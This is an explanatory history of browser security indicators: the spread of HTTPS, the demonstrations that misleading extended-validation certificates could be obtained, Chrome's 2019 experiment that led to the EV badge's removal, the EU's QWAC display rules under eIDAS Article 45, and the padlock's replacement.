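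Firefox began marking every HTTP page as insecure a year later, in version 70, which Mozilla released on 22 October 2019 (*Firefox Release Notes*, 2019). Mozilla's *Improved Security and Privacy Indicators in Firefox 70* (2019) reported that Firefox loaded about 80% of pages over HTTPS, and said that the grey lock was meant to draw less attention to what was now the default.

### Why HTTPS spread

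*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the HTTPS share of Chrome page loads rose from about 30–45% in 2015, depending on the operating system, to 95–99% around 2020. Changelog's *Let's Encrypt* quotes lower worldwide figures of 58% for June 2017 and 81% about two and a half years later.

The labels can't have started the rise in encrypted traffic, because large sites had already been switching for years. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018) dates YouTube's move to 2014 and Wikipedia's to 2015. In the network traffic it analysed, Google and Facebook accounted for around 65% of encrypted data in 2016. A few companies could therefore greatly increase the encrypted share of traffic even if no small site switched.

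Small sites needed cheap certificates, and Let's Encrypt, which opened in late 2015, offered them for free. *Let's Encrypt* (2019) reports that the service issued some 538 million certificates, covering 223 million domains, in little more than three years. However, *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found that only 54% of the domains that had obtained a certificate from the service were using it.

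Hosting companies could do the installation for their customers. Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, scanned a million sites in August 2017 and then signed up with the main hosting companies as ordinary customers. Among sites outside the top 10,000, 80.6% on Cloudflare supported HTTPS, compared with 23.8% on GoDaddy. Cloudflare turned on HTTPS automatically and for free, while GoDaddy charged extra for it on some plans and did not offer it on its cheapest website-builder plan.

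This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the default, because owners who care about security may choose Cloudflare in the first place. The French company OVH also turned on HTTPS automatically, yet only 49.2% of its smaller sites supported it. Still, the age of a site and the software on its server barely predicted whether it supported HTTPS, which makes cost and convenience more plausible explanations.

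Google's search engine had also begun ranking HTTPS sites slightly higher before the first labels appeared. Felt, Barnes and colleagues called this "a very lightweight signal" that should in theory encourage sites that care about their ranking to adopt HTTPS, but they did not measure its effect. They attributed growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms such as Squarespace, and growth among top sites to public demand and to new browser features that work only over HTTPS. Their data ended a few weeks after the labels appeared.

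Some evidence suggests that the labels helped move sites to HTTPS. In the three months after Chrome 56, the share of desktop page visits that went to HTTP pages with password or card forms fell by 23%, according to Schechter. But there was no control group, and these pages were already becoming less common. Mozilla reported that the proportion of login forms fully protected by HTTPS rose from nearly 40% to nearly 70% during 2016, when only Firefox's edition for developers displayed the crossed-out lock. Developers may have fixed their sites after seeing it, or the sites might have switched anyway.

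Google's count of 100 popular sites suggests a larger effect. The number using HTTPS by default rose from 24 to 44 in the year to February 2017, just after the first labels appeared, and to 81 in the following year. By July 2018, when Chrome began marking all HTTP pages, it had reached only 83. So if the labels led these sites to switch, most of the effect came from the early labels and the announced plan, because few sites were left to switch by the time of the general warning. Cheaper certificates and sites copying each other could have caused the same acceleration. The labels probably sped up a change that free certificates and hosting companies had made possible, but nobody ran an experiment to measure by how much.

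### Pressure on site owners

The labels were meant to influence site owners as well as users. Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* said the warning helps people understand their connection and "motivates the site's owner to improve the security of their site". DigiCert, which sells certificates, told businesses that a site without HTTPS would damage their brand and sales. A label can motivate owners even if customers ignore it, as long as owners believe that customers pay attention.

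Contacting site owners directly would spare users the warnings, but it appears to be a weak substitute. In *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, Zeng, Li and colleagues emailed the owners of sites with faulty or outdated HTTPS settings in a randomised experiment, and found a limited but statistically significant effect. A browser warning is harder for an owner to miss, but Zeng and colleagues noted that it confuses visitors and may lead them to take later warnings less seriously. Owners also need an affordable way to remove the warning, and by 2018 many could do so for free.

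## 2017–2019: the experiment behind the removal of the extended-validation badge

An extended-validation (EV) badge could protect users from phishing only if fraudsters had trouble getting one and users reacted when it was missing. Small laboratory studies in the 2000s had already cast doubt on whether users reacted. In 2017 the researchers James Burton and Ian Carroll separately showed that anyone could get an EV certificate with a misleading name for less than $200. Apple removed the company name from Safari in 2018. In January 2019 Google's Chrome team hid the badge from 1% of Chrome users to see whether they would behave differently.

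### A company called "Identity Verified"

Burton (2017), in *First part of phishing with EV*, described registering a British company called "Identity Verified", a name meant to reassure people by itself. He chose a type of company that can leave "limited" off its name, so that nothing in the name would suggest a company. He paid a company formation agent less than £40, and the company existed by the next day.

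He also needed a phone number that a certificate authority could look up in an independent directory. Dun & Bradstreet, a business information firm that many authorities relied on, listed his mobile number a few days after he filled in a form. Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, was offering a free 30-day trial of EV certificates and issued him one in just over a day. Its rival Comodo turned him down, citing compliance issues.

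Burton then copied the Google and PayPal sites to nothing.org.uk. Chrome displayed both the company name and the domain, so a careful visitor could still have seen that the domain was wrong. Safari displayed the company name in place of the domain, so a visitor would have seen a PayPal login page beneath the words "Identity Verified".

Everything in the certificate was true, because Burton had registered the company with a genuine address and genuine identification, and Symantec had confirmed that it existed. In *Obtaining an EV cert for phishing* (Burton, 2017), a message to the CA/Browser Forum's mailing list, he added that the agent had never checked his identity, so a criminal could have used stolen details that cost a few pounds online. But he called the total amount of work "massive". A fraudster who needs only a padlock can get a certificate automatically and for free, so the extra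 work would be worthwhile only if a company name fooled people who would not be fooled by a padlock alone.

### A second Stripe, Inc

Carroll used the name of a company that people already trusted. The payments company Stripe, Inc was registered in Delaware, but each American state keeps its own company register, so Carroll could register another Stripe, Inc in Kentucky for $100. He then paid Comodo $77 for an EV certificate for his site, stripe.ian.sh. Bramus (2018), in *Extended Validation Is Broken*, quotes Carroll's estimate that the process took less than an hour of his time, and about 48 hours from registering the company to receiving the certificate.

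The badge showed a company's name and country but not its state, so Carroll's looked exactly like the real Stripe's. In Safari, the name also hid the domain. Carroll wrote that an attacker no longer needed a convincing domain because "Safari will happily cover it with a nice green bar" (quoted in Willison, 2017, *12th December 2017*).

Comodo revoked the certificate in March 2018, saying Carroll had chosen the name for its potential to confuse. GoDaddy then issued him another certificate for the same company and revoked it within hours, according to Burton's *Final part of phishing with EV*. Two months after revoking the first certificate, Comodo apologised and offered Carroll a new one. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018) explains that Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone, since his site contained an essay about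 the problem and not a copy of Stripe's pages.

The GoDaddy certificate started an argument on Mozilla's security mailing list. In *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*, Hardeman (2018) was aghast that a second authority had issued one after the first controversy, but agreed that it had broken no rule. Jonathan Rudenberg replied that nothing had gone wrong: "Corporate entity names are not unique, which is why EV is not useful." Wayne Thayer of Mozilla said authorities must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if they find its contents misleading, and thought Comodo and GoDaddy had done what the rules required. Hardeman argued that the name was misleading because most people who see "Stripe" will think of the payments company. Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Chrome, asked what would then happen to a small company that got its certificate first and later turned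 out to share its name with a famous one.

Sleevi's question is hard for defenders of the badge to answer. If certificate authorities issue a certificate to every registered company, customers can't tell from the badge which Stripe they are dealing with. If the authorities refuse the less famous Stripe, they are deciding which businesses deserve a certificate in their own name, and revoking a certificate can take an honest company's site offline. DigiCert (2018) conceded that researchers could legitimately obtain EV certificates in the names of Stripe and Cloudflare, a large internet company, under the guidelines of the time. It also conceded that the industry's process for resolving such conflicts was not well defined.

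Carroll's next test suggests that the certificate authorities' checks relied on weak records. *Concerns with Dun & Bradstreet as a QIIS* (Carroll, 2018) reports that the firm moved his Stripe, Inc to an address in Ohio that did not exist, just because he asked. It also accepted an address for his own "Cloudflare, Inc" that differed from the real Cloudflare's by one house number. He passed Comodo's checks for the Cloudflare certificate, including a phone call to the number he had supplied, but Comodo deleted the order before issuing the certificate and never told him why.

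Burton also quoted a simpler scenario from Gervase Markham of Mozilla, in which a new shop gets an EV certificate shortly before Christmas, takes people's money for a week and disappears. Checking for confusing names would not help, because the shop uses its own name.

### Safari removes the company name

In June 2018, Apple told certificate authorities that it had removed the company name from Safari. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 44 Meeting in London, England, 6-7 June 2018* (2018), Apple based the change on research and customer input, and said that a company's name is less closely tied to a user's intended destination than a domain name is. Safari 12, released on 17 September (Apple, *Safari 12 Release Notes*, 2018), showed the domain for every site and coloured it green if the site had an EV certificate. Users could see the real domain again, which removed the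 most dangerous feature of both demonstrations. DigiCert (2019), in a page it later updated, wrote that Apple also dropped the green lettering in 2020.

By then the badge was already missing from much of the web. In September 2018, the security writer Troy Hunt pointed out in *Extended Validation Certificates are Dead* that Chrome didn't display it on phones, where people did nearly two thirds of their browsing, so a company could not tell its customers to expect it. He also noted that Twitter used an EV certificate in some countries and not in others. A day earlier, he had replaced the EV certificate on his own site with an ordinary one, and none of his readers, who knew far more about certificates than most people, had mentioned it.

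That is only an anecdote, but the underlying problem is serious. Chrome users normally saw no badge, because only about 6% of page visits in Chrome's January 2019 data were to pages with EV certificates.

### Two weeks without the badge

From 15 to 28 January 2019, Thompson and colleagues hid the badge from a randomly assigned 1% of people using Chrome's stable version, which installs by default, and compared them with another 1% who kept it. Each group contained millions of installed copies of Chrome. On a site with an EV certificate, people in the first group saw a padlock and the address but no company name. The only notice of the change was a message in a developers' console that 2% of users opened.

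In earlier studies, researchers had asked people what they would do or watched a few dozen in a laboratory. Chrome could record what people did on sites they had chosen to visit, using their own passwords and money. Most of the measures below are rates per EV page visit. The figure for card details is how often people accepted Chrome's offers to fill in a saved card.

| | With badge | Without badge | 95% confidence interval for the difference, in percentage points |
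|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all page visits that went to EV pages | 6.18% | 6.18% | −0.03 to +0.03 |
| Visit ended by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% | −0.15 to +0.03 |
| Form submitted | 43.45% | 43.49% | −0.30 to +0.37 |
| Card details filled | 55.52% | 55.91% | −1.21 to +1.99 |
| Download started | 3.77% | 3.44% | −1.05 to +0.38 |
| Page Info opened | 0.25% | 0.02% | −0.24 to −0.22 |

A confidence interval is roughly the range of true differences that fits the data. It matters here because a study can miss an effect by being too small. This study was large enough to rule out all but a tiny effect on forms. The missing badge is unlikely to have stopped more than about one form submission in 145, or more than one card payment in 46 at the stage when Chrome offered to fill in the details. The result for downloads is much less certain, because the data also fit a fall of more than a quarter.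 Time spent on pages, which the researchers had to measure again in May because of a bug, did not differ significantly either.

The badge made people open Page Info, the panel behind the icon beside the address, more often. People who saw the badge opened it on one in 400 visits to EV pages, compared with one in 5,000 for people who didn't. But few of these extra openings led to any action in the panel. People with the badge opened the certificate's details 2.2 times per 100,000 page visits, and those without it 1.7 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

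Thompson and colleagues suggested that people may have clicked the badge by accident, because it was a large target next to the address, or out of curiosity that didn't affect their decisions. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Accidental clicks are plausible. *Apple's Safari no longer displays the lock icon on its address bar*, published in Manual do Usuário, describes its writer's relief when Safari removed the padlock in 2025, after having clicked it countless times and never on purpose. If curiosity is the explanation, it is a little too simple to say that users never noticed the badge, because some noticed it without changing what they did.

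### Fewer visits to one site

The researchers could also see which sites users visited if those users had chosen to sync their browsing with Google. They examined the 20 most popular EV sites, which they did not name. For each site they compared the number of visits, a score for how actively people used it, and how much that score changed during a visit, for 60 comparisons in all.

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. By that standard, 60 comparisons should yield about three significant results even if the badge has no effect. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here it lowers the threshold from 5% to about 0.08%, so a result has to be far more extreme to count as significant.

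Six sites had a significant result before the correction, and one did after it. People with the badge visited that site 18.57 times on average, and people without it visited 14.31 times, or 23% less often (p = .00005). Thompson and colleagues called the effect small because the number of visits varies a great deal from person to person, though a difference of that size might still matter to the site's owner. They also cautioned that these counts don't account for differences in how much people browsed overall.

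The correction makes false alarms rarer but real effects easier to miss. Before the correction, five of the 20 sites had significantly fewer visits without the badge, when chance would produce about one significant difference, in either direction. This is suggestive, but the same people may have visited several of these sites, so the five results may not be independent. If the badge had been keeping people on EV sites in general, the share of visits going to EV pages should have fallen when it disappeared, but that share stayed at 6.18%. It seems possible that the badge mattered at a few sites. Since the names are secret, outsiders can't check whether those sites were banks, for instance, or had told their customers to look for the badge.

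### Wrong countries and a strange address

Thompson and colleagues used online surveys for questions they could not test in people's own browsers. Testing whether Carroll's trick would work across national borders, for example, would have required making Chrome display false information. Instead, they showed 592 Americans a picture of PayPal's login page and 650 people in the UK a picture of HSBC's, and asked how comfortable they would feel logging in. All the pictures had the right company name in the badge, but the country code beside it varied. The table gives the share who felt "very comfortable".

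| Country code in the badge | US participants | UK participants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63% | 48% |
| Mexico | 63% | 56% |
| Russia | 61% | 46% |
| Brazil | 56% | 44% |
| None | 68% | 56% |

The differences were not statistically significant in either country. When explaining their answers, at most 8% of participants in any American group and 5% in any British group mentioned an odd country code, and those who noticed it were not always worried. One wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." Because the survey asked about comfort before anyone logged in, it probably made people more attentive than they would be at home.

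Of the British participants who gave reasons, 21% to 35%, depending on the group, said they felt comfortable because they saw a sign of HTTPS such as the padlock. At most 2% in any group, British or American, mentioned the EV certificate. One participant wrote that the padlock made the site seem secure enough to use safely. A fraudster with a misleading EV certificate might therefore succeed mainly because of the padlock that comes with it, which a free certificate would also provide.

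A second survey, of 595 people, compared Safari's old design, which showed the company name, with its new one, which showed the domain in green. Among Americans, 50% felt very comfortable with one design and 47% with the other. In the UK, the figures were 43% and 42%. The differences were again not significant. Some participants were uneasy because they could not see the web address, which supports Apple's decision to bring it back.

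A better display of the address might help people recognize a fake site, even if company names don't. In November 2018 the researchers showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com. The domain is tinyurl.com, at the end, and whoever controls it can put anything they like in front of it. The researchers tested seven versions of the address bar. Chrome's existing design hardly emphasised the domain, while the others emphasised it in different ways, including one that displayed only "tinyurl.com".

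When asked to identify the website, 85% of participants said it was Google, and 13% identified it correctly from the address. The question was a little ambiguous, since the page looked like Google's. When participants later explained how comfortable they felt, 23% to 33% of each group said the address looked odd, so more people were suspicious than had identified the site correctly. One person, though, felt very comfortable "Because the URL looks like a Google page should." No version made people significantly less comfortable about logging in, even the one without the word "google" in the address bar.

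### What a test on genuine sites can prove

The field experiment addressed the main objections to the older studies. Its participants were Chrome users who had had years to get used to the badge, rather than students playing a role, and nobody told them to look for fakes. To someone logging in, a genuine site without its badge looks the same as a perfect copy at an almost identical address. People submitted their forms as usual when the badge was missing, so its absence would be very unlikely to protect them from such a copy.

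Many phishing sites, though, have addresses that don't closely resemble the real ones. Thompson and colleagues acknowledged that someone on a fake PayPal site with an obviously wrong address might notice the missing badge, check the address and leave. In their experiment the address was always right, so checking it would have reassured people. The tinyurl.com survey makes it doubtful that many people would spot a wrong address, but it didn't test whether a missing badge would prompt them to check.

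The experiment also removed the badge from every site at once. Someone who noticed it missing from her bank's site would have found it missing from other sites too, and could reasonably have concluded that Chrome had changed. In a real attack, only the fake site would lack the badge. Any alarm on the first day would also have faded over the two weeks, making it harder to see in the averages. These objections would matter more if many people had noticed the change, but nothing in the results suggests that they did. Still, the experiment would have missed some reactions. The researchers mentioned that people might have entered a throwaway password, which Chrome would have counted as an ordinary form submission.

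The experiment also could not show that the badge misled anyone, because Thompson and colleagues removed it only from honest sites, where they expected people at worst to become more cautious. To measure false reassurance, they would have had to put a badge on dishonest sites and see whether more people trusted them. The country-code survey comes closest to this, but every version displayed the company's name, so it compared correct badges with incorrect ones rather than with no badge at all.

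Burton and Carroll proved that a misleading badge was obtainable, but they too didn't measure whether it would fool more people than a padlock. The experiment makes their attacks look less dangerous than they first seemed, because a badge that people ignore is of little use to a fraudster. The old Safari was an exception, since its badge hid the domain even from people who ignored the company name.

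Together, the two kinds of evidence still make a good case against the badge. It doesn't protect people who ignore it, and if people could learn to rely on it, fraudsters would have a reason to register companies with confusing names, as Burton and Carroll did, and the checks would not reliably stop them. Anyone who wanted to keep the badge would have needed both a display that people act on and a way to stop companies from getting such names.

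### Chrome 77 and Firefox 70

Chrome's team announced its decision on 8 August 2019. In *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators*, O'Brien (2019) wrote that the badge did not protect people as intended, because users did not appear to make safer choices, such as withholding a password, when it changed or disappeared. The badge also took up space, could display confusing company names, and did not fit Chrome's plan to treat secure connections as neutral rather than advertise them. On Chromium's site, the team acknowledged that no single study proved the badge completely ineffective or impossible to improve. It based its decision on the research as a whole and on its design principles.

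This claim was more careful than "users are better off without the badge", and the evidence supports it. Space in the address bar is scarce, so there is little reason to give it to a sign that can't be shown to help, even if the sign does no harm. On a fake site, the address is more useful than the badge, but a technical writer on Mozilla's developer mailing list complained that the badge often left so little room for the address that the bar became practically unusable.

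Thompson and colleagues recommended that browsers remove the badge and also interrupt users when a site's identity looks suspicious, for example when its domain closely resembles a popular one. In their slides, they contrasted a car's "check engine" light with an imaginary "engine OK" light. Their experiment did not compare the badge with such a warning, so the advice to interrupt users rests on earlier research in which full-page warnings had stopped people.

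Mozilla announced the same change four days after Chrome. Hofmann (2019), in *Intent to Ship*, cited doubts about whether users notice when a positive indicator is missing, and pointed out that nobody had fixed the problem of duplicate company names 18 months after someone obtained a certificate with one. He added that Safari and Microsoft's Edge had already stopped displaying the name. In October, Mozilla also cited the Chrome experiment in its public explanation. The PKI Consortium's *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* (2019), speaking for the certificate industry, called the removal a mistake.

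Mozilla still used some positive indicators. The version of Firefox that dropped the company name also added a permanent shield icon, which was purple when the browser was blocking trackers on a page, grey when it had found none, and crossed out when the user had turned the protection off. Unlike the EV badge, the shield showed something Firefox itself was doing, and clicking it led to the settings.

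Chrome 77 was due on 10 September 2019, according to Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals*, and Firefox 70 came out on 22 October. Both browsers moved the company's name rather than deleting it, Chrome to Page Info and Firefox to the similar panel behind its padlock. According to hanno and the developers who replied in *Move EV cert UI out of URL Bar*, Firefox made the change by switching off a setting, so an expert user could switch the badge back on.

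On the day of the Firefox release, Walsh (2019) asked in *Firefox removes UI for site identity* why the page that opens after an update did not mention the change. Hofmann replied that the omission was unintentional. Walsh agreed that the vast majority of users had not known the badge was there, but thought the others deserved to be told.

Moving the name to a panel effectively removed it for most people, and Mozilla acknowledged that the change would hide it from the majority of users. In the Chrome experiment, only 0.45% of the people without a badge opened Page Info during the two weeks. The panel is useful to someone who already has a question about a site and knows where to look, such as a fraud investigator or a cautious buyer. It can't prompt people to question a site, though the badge rarely did so either.

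## 2019–2026: certificate authorities object and EU law requires identity display

When Chrome and Firefox moved company names out of the address bar in 2019, certificate authorities objected that the browser makers should have improved the extended-validation (EV) badge instead. The browser makers did not restore the badge. But EU law already provided for similar certificates, and in 2024 the EU required browsers to display the identities in them.

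The PKI Consortium, then called the CA Security Council, set out the industry's case most fully. Its members sold EV certificates and stood to lose business if the badge disappeared. The consortium argued that phishing was very rare on EV sites, and that people could have learned to rely on the badge if browsers had displayed it consistently. Without the badge, people had only the web address to go by, and Google's own researchers had said that people have "a really hard time understanding URLs".

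Phishing filters did not solve the problem either. The consortium cited a 2018 NSS Labs report, according to which Google's Safe Browsing blocked about 79% of phishing sites when they were new and 95% after two days, by which time most such sites had shut down. A certificate authority, by contrast, checks a company before anyone sees its badge.

### Phishing was rare on EV sites

The consortium's best figures came from *Certified Phishing* (Drury and Meyer, 2019), which compared almost 10,000 valid certificates from phishing sites with almost 40,000 from harmless ones. The consortium quoted it as finding that EV certificates made up 0.4% of the phishing group and 7% of the harmless group, while Let's Encrypt's free certificates made up 34% and 17%. The consortium also cited a study of 3,494 encrypted phishing sites from February 2019, none of which had an EV certificate.

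A site with an EV certificate is unlikely to be a phishing site, but someone on a fake site has to draw a conclusion from the lack of a badge, which is much harder. Suppose a page is equally likely to be phishing or harmless, and Drury and Meyer's proportions apply. If the page has an EV certificate, the chance that it is phishing falls from 50% to about 5%. If it doesn't, the chance rises only to about 52%, because 93% of harmless sites have no EV certificate either.

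A missing badge can therefore warn a customer only if she knows to expect one on that site and notices that it is gone. In Chrome's 2019 field experiment, people submitted forms about as often without the badge.

The low rate of phishing on EV sites also doesn't prove that the badge protected anyone. The rate would be low if customers relied on the badge and the vetting kept fraudsters out, but it would also be low if customers ignored the badge, because fraudsters would then have no reason to pay for it.

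Drury and Meyer concluded that it is generally impossible to tell phishing sites from harmless ones by their certificates' contents alone. But they found that phishing sites imitating popular targets typically did not copy the issuer and owner details in the real site's certificate. Software could use this better than people can, because it can store the details of a bank's real certificate and compare them on every visit.

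Entrust, a certificate authority, told customers that major anti-phishing services already used EV certificates to identify safe sites. The PKI Consortium added that the police can use the registered name to trace a site's owner. Neither benefit depends on a badge in the address bar, because the certificate contains the same information with or without one.

### Could people have learned to use the badge?

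The consortium compared the badge to a seat belt, which people notice is missing because they are used to feeling it. It blamed browsers for displaying EV inconsistently, and Chrome did leave the badge out on phones. It proposed a green lock and address for sites with a verified identity and black ones for the rest, with the owner's name one click away. A pop-up would explain the colours for a few months.

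In *Website Identity Notification*, Stojmenović and colleagues (2019) tested a prototype with simple notices about whether a site had a verified identity, and found that these notices can help people tell real sites from potentially fraudulent ones. This is the best experimental support for the industry's position. It suggests that a simpler display could work and that poor design was part of the old badge's problem.

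However, some participants distrusted the notices and wrongly believed they could judge a site by its appearance. The researchers concluded that users would need more background knowledge. A prototype test can't show whether people would keep looking at the notices after months of daily use. Teaching can also backfire, as it seems to have done in Jackson and colleagues' study, where trained participants accepted more imitation browser windows than the control group did.

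The seat belt is a poor comparison because a belt protects people who never think about it, and nearly every car has one. Only organisations that pass the checks can get an EV certificate, so people would keep visiting honest sites without the badge and learn that its absence is normal. The consortium also pointed to stop signs, which it said became useful once they looked the same everywhere. But a stop sign marks a place where drivers have to act, while the EV badge marked sites where users could carry on, so they had to notice when it was missing and stop.

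The proposed green lock could also have falsely reassured more users. James Burton's company "Identity Verified" would have qualified for the same green lock as a bank, and visitors would have had to click to see whose identity it was. The PKI Consortium wrote that an EV display assures users that a site "is likely to be safe from phishing", but under the industry's own guidelines, an EV certificate does not assure users that a company deals honestly.

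The consortium doubted that a better-known badge would attract fraudsters. After a first scam, the authority would probably revoke the company's certificate and put the company on a flag list, which authorities were planning to share, so a fraudster would need a new company for each scam. This would raise the fraudster's costs, but perhaps not by much, since Burton's company cost him less than £40. The list would also stop a company only after its first scam, a weakness the consortium had criticised in phishing filters.

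People did notice Twitter's blue check mark, which used to mean that Twitter had confirmed who ran a prominent account. In November 2022 Twitter began selling it for $8 a month without checking identities. Within days somebody bought one for an account imitating the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free, and the real company had to apologise for the misleading message. The case illustrates how valuable a familiar mark can be to an impostor, but it doesn't show how well EV vetting would have held up, because Twitter had dropped the identity check altogether and certificate authorities never did.

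The consortium was right that people read web addresses badly, as the Chrome team's own survey had shown. But a domain name is unique, whereas two companies can both be called Stripe, Inc.

The consortium also argued that users differ, and that helping some is better than helping none. The Chrome experiment measured averages, so it doesn't rule out that the badge helped a few careful people. Those people can still open the panel when they are suspicious.

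### What Article 45 requires

The EU wanted website identities displayed for reasons beyond phishing. Its *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, provided for qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which link a website to a verified person or organisation. Mozilla describes a QWAC in a Firefox code comment as "essentially an EV certificate (EU's version)". But browser makers decide which authorities to trust for ordinary and EV certificates, while supervisory bodies in the EU's member states decide which may issue QWACs.

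The 2014 version of Article 45 put no duty on browsers. Slides by Bailey (2022) quote a 2021 EU impact assessment, which said that browsers made QWACs "unusable" for traders by refusing to display them clearly. The assessment also said that QWACs served a "right to know" the identity of websites under consumer law. This is easier to defend than the claim that a badge stops phishing, because a customer in a dispute with a shop needs its legal name, even if seeing that name would not have protected her from a fake site.

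*Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) rewrote Article 45 of the European Union's eIDAS regulation to require browser makers to recognise qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), support them technically and display their identity data "in a user-friendly manner". Browser makers can't impose mandatory requirements on QWACs beyond those in the law. Small companies are exempt during their first five years of providing a browser. Article 45 doesn't specify where on the screen the identity should appear.

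### Objections from browser makers and security researchers

The more serious objection was that a careless or coerced authority might certify an eavesdropper's key for a bank's domain, which would let the eavesdropper pose as the bank and read its customers' encrypted traffic.

Browser makers drop certificate authorities that break the rules. With Chrome 127, for instance, Google restricted its trust in Entrust's certificates because of "sustained compliance failures". Critics feared that browser makers would lose this power over any authority that an EU government had approved. MLex (2023), a regulatory news service, reported that browser makers worried they would have to accept QWACs that didn't meet their own security standards. In *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet*, the Internet Society (2023) called the draft ambiguous and said it risked undermining trust in browsers.

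Supporters of the proposal rejected the claim that QWACs bypass browsers' checks. Bundesdruckerei, a German company, called it "a serious misunderstanding" because QWACs go through a standardised checking process of their own. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) reports that security researchers and browser makers published open letters against the proposal, and that some of their opponents called the arguments disinformation.

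Critics also objected to the display itself. Bozho, in *eIDAS 2.0, QWACs And The Security Of The Web*, summarised a Mozilla position paper as saying that the EU was basically asking for EV certificates again. Helme, in *Looks like a duck, swims like a duck, QWACs like a duck*, opposed both EV certificates and QWACs because they work only if the user does something. The Internet Society, in *Mandated Qualified Web Authentication Certificates*, argued from experience that giving users more security information does not make them safer, and preferred secure defaults with alerts only when something is wrong.

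Bundesdruckerei's description of QWACs gives some support to this worry. It wrote that they let people be sure that a "real, trustworthy person or organisation" runs a website, but an identity check establishes only that the person or organisation is real.

### The safeguards

Under an exception in Article 45a of the final law, a browser maker with substantiated concerns about a security breach or the integrity of particular certificates may take precautions against those certificates. It must then promptly explain its actions in writing to the Commission, the supervisory body, the authority that issued the certificates and the organisations that hold them. The supervisory body investigates, and if it decides not to withdraw the certificates' qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

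Browser makers can therefore act before making their case, but they don't make the final decision. The exception is also narrow, and might not cover repeated rule-breaking without a known breach, which resembles Google's stated reason for acting against Entrust.

A technical arrangement gives users more protection. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) says that browser makers remain free to encrypt traffic and authenticate domains as they think best, and allows a QWAC to be separate from the certificate that secures the connection. Feisty Duck's *QWAC Technical Details Emerge* and Chromium's *qwac_web_contents_observer.cc*, a file of browser code, describe how this works:

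1. The browser sets up an encrypted connection using the site's ordinary certificate.
2. The site's reply includes a header that points to a separate file, called a binding.
3. The browser downloads the binding, in which the QWAC's holder has signed a list of the ordinary certificates it endorses.
4. The browser checks the signature and confirms that the list includes the certificate in use. It can then display the identity from the QWAC.

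If an authority wrongly issued a separate QWAC, a fraudulent site might display a false name, but nobody could use that QWAC to intercept traffic to the genuine site. Separation therefore largely answers the objection about encryption, though not the one about display. It also creates work for browser makers, who have to write code to fetch and check bindings, and for site operators, who have to obtain extra certificates and keep the bindings up to date. Feisty Duck describes a simpler alternative, in which a site uses a single certificate for both encryption and identity.

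### What browsers display in late 2026

The amended regulation required the Commission to name technical standards for QWACs by 21 May 2025. The Commission did so almost seven months late, on 16 December, and its rules apply from 6 January 2027 to give certificate authorities time for audits. Neither text sets a separate date for browsers, but 6 January 2027 is in practice their deadline, because browsers don't have to recognise a QWAC unless it meets the legal requirements, and the standards for judging this apply from that date. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) still described the requirements as "upcoming" in July.

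Firefox was ready early, with version 153, released on 21 July 2026, which according to Mozilla "verifies and displays" QWACs. Keeler turned the feature on for computers in *enable QWACs by default on desktop*, noting that it did not affect Firefox for Android. Firefox Focus, a separate mobile browser, had gained its own QWAC display in version 150. The release notes for version 153 do not mention company names returning to the address bar. They announce a red icon there that lights up when a site is using the visitor's location, which fits the move towards drawing attention to possible problems.

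Chrome's developers chose Page Info, the panel that has held EV company names since 2019, for the identity display. Chromium's *VerifyQWACs* changes the icon and text of the panel's certificate row for QWACs, but only when an experimental setting is on. Chromium included the code for fetching separate QWACs by version 140. Developers often keep such settings off for ordinary users until a feature is due, so the code is better evidence of Chrome's design than of what most people see today. Apple does not appear to have announced anything comparable for Safari, although the same duty applies to that browser.

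Firefox users who want a more visible sign that a site has a QWAC can install *eIDAS QWAC Validator*, an add-on from Italy's digital agency, AgID. It shows a grey EU flag beside the address and colours the flag in when the site has a QWAC. The add-on had nine users in December 2025, though probably few people had heard of it.

Hardly anyone opened Page Info in Chrome's 2019 experiment. If Chrome displays QWACs only there, very few people will see them, and regulators may have to decide whether that is "user-friendly" enough.

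## 2019–2023: Chrome replaces the padlock after finding it misread

Chrome and Firefox demoted the extended-validation (EV) badge because people ignored it, but the complaint against the padlock was that people who noticed it thought it promised more than an encrypted connection. This misunderstanding mattered less when few phishing sites used HTTPS, but by 2019 most did. Chrome's team measured how people interpreted the icon, tested a replacement on some users, and released it to everyone in version 117.

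### Phishing sites move to HTTPS

In January 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn about unencrypted pages that collect passwords, as phishing pages usually do. Within months Netcraft, a company that tracks phishing, reported a threefold rise in phishing sites using HTTPS, although most still used HTTP. Based on the timing, Netcraft suggested that fraudsters might be avoiding the new warnings. A fraudster who gets a certificate to avoid a warning also gets a padlock, which may make the site look more legitimate than it did before the warnings existed.

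Netcraft also considered more ordinary explanations. Fraudsters often put phishing pages on legitimate sites they have hacked, so many of these pages would have moved to HTTPS simply because the sites did. Some fraudsters may also have begun to prefer HTTPS sites as targets to hack.

The security company PhishLabs (2019) had tracked HTTPS on phishing sites since 2015. It found HTTPS on 49% of them in the third quarter of 2018, 46% in the fourth and 58% in the first quarter of 2019. John LaCour of PhishLabs thought attackers were taking advantage of free domain-validated certificates, but he also pointed out that most phishing pages were on hacked legitimate sites, whose owners were adopting HTTPS because browsers warned visitors when it was missing. If he was right, those warnings helped put padlocks on phishing pages even when the attackers hadn't sought them.

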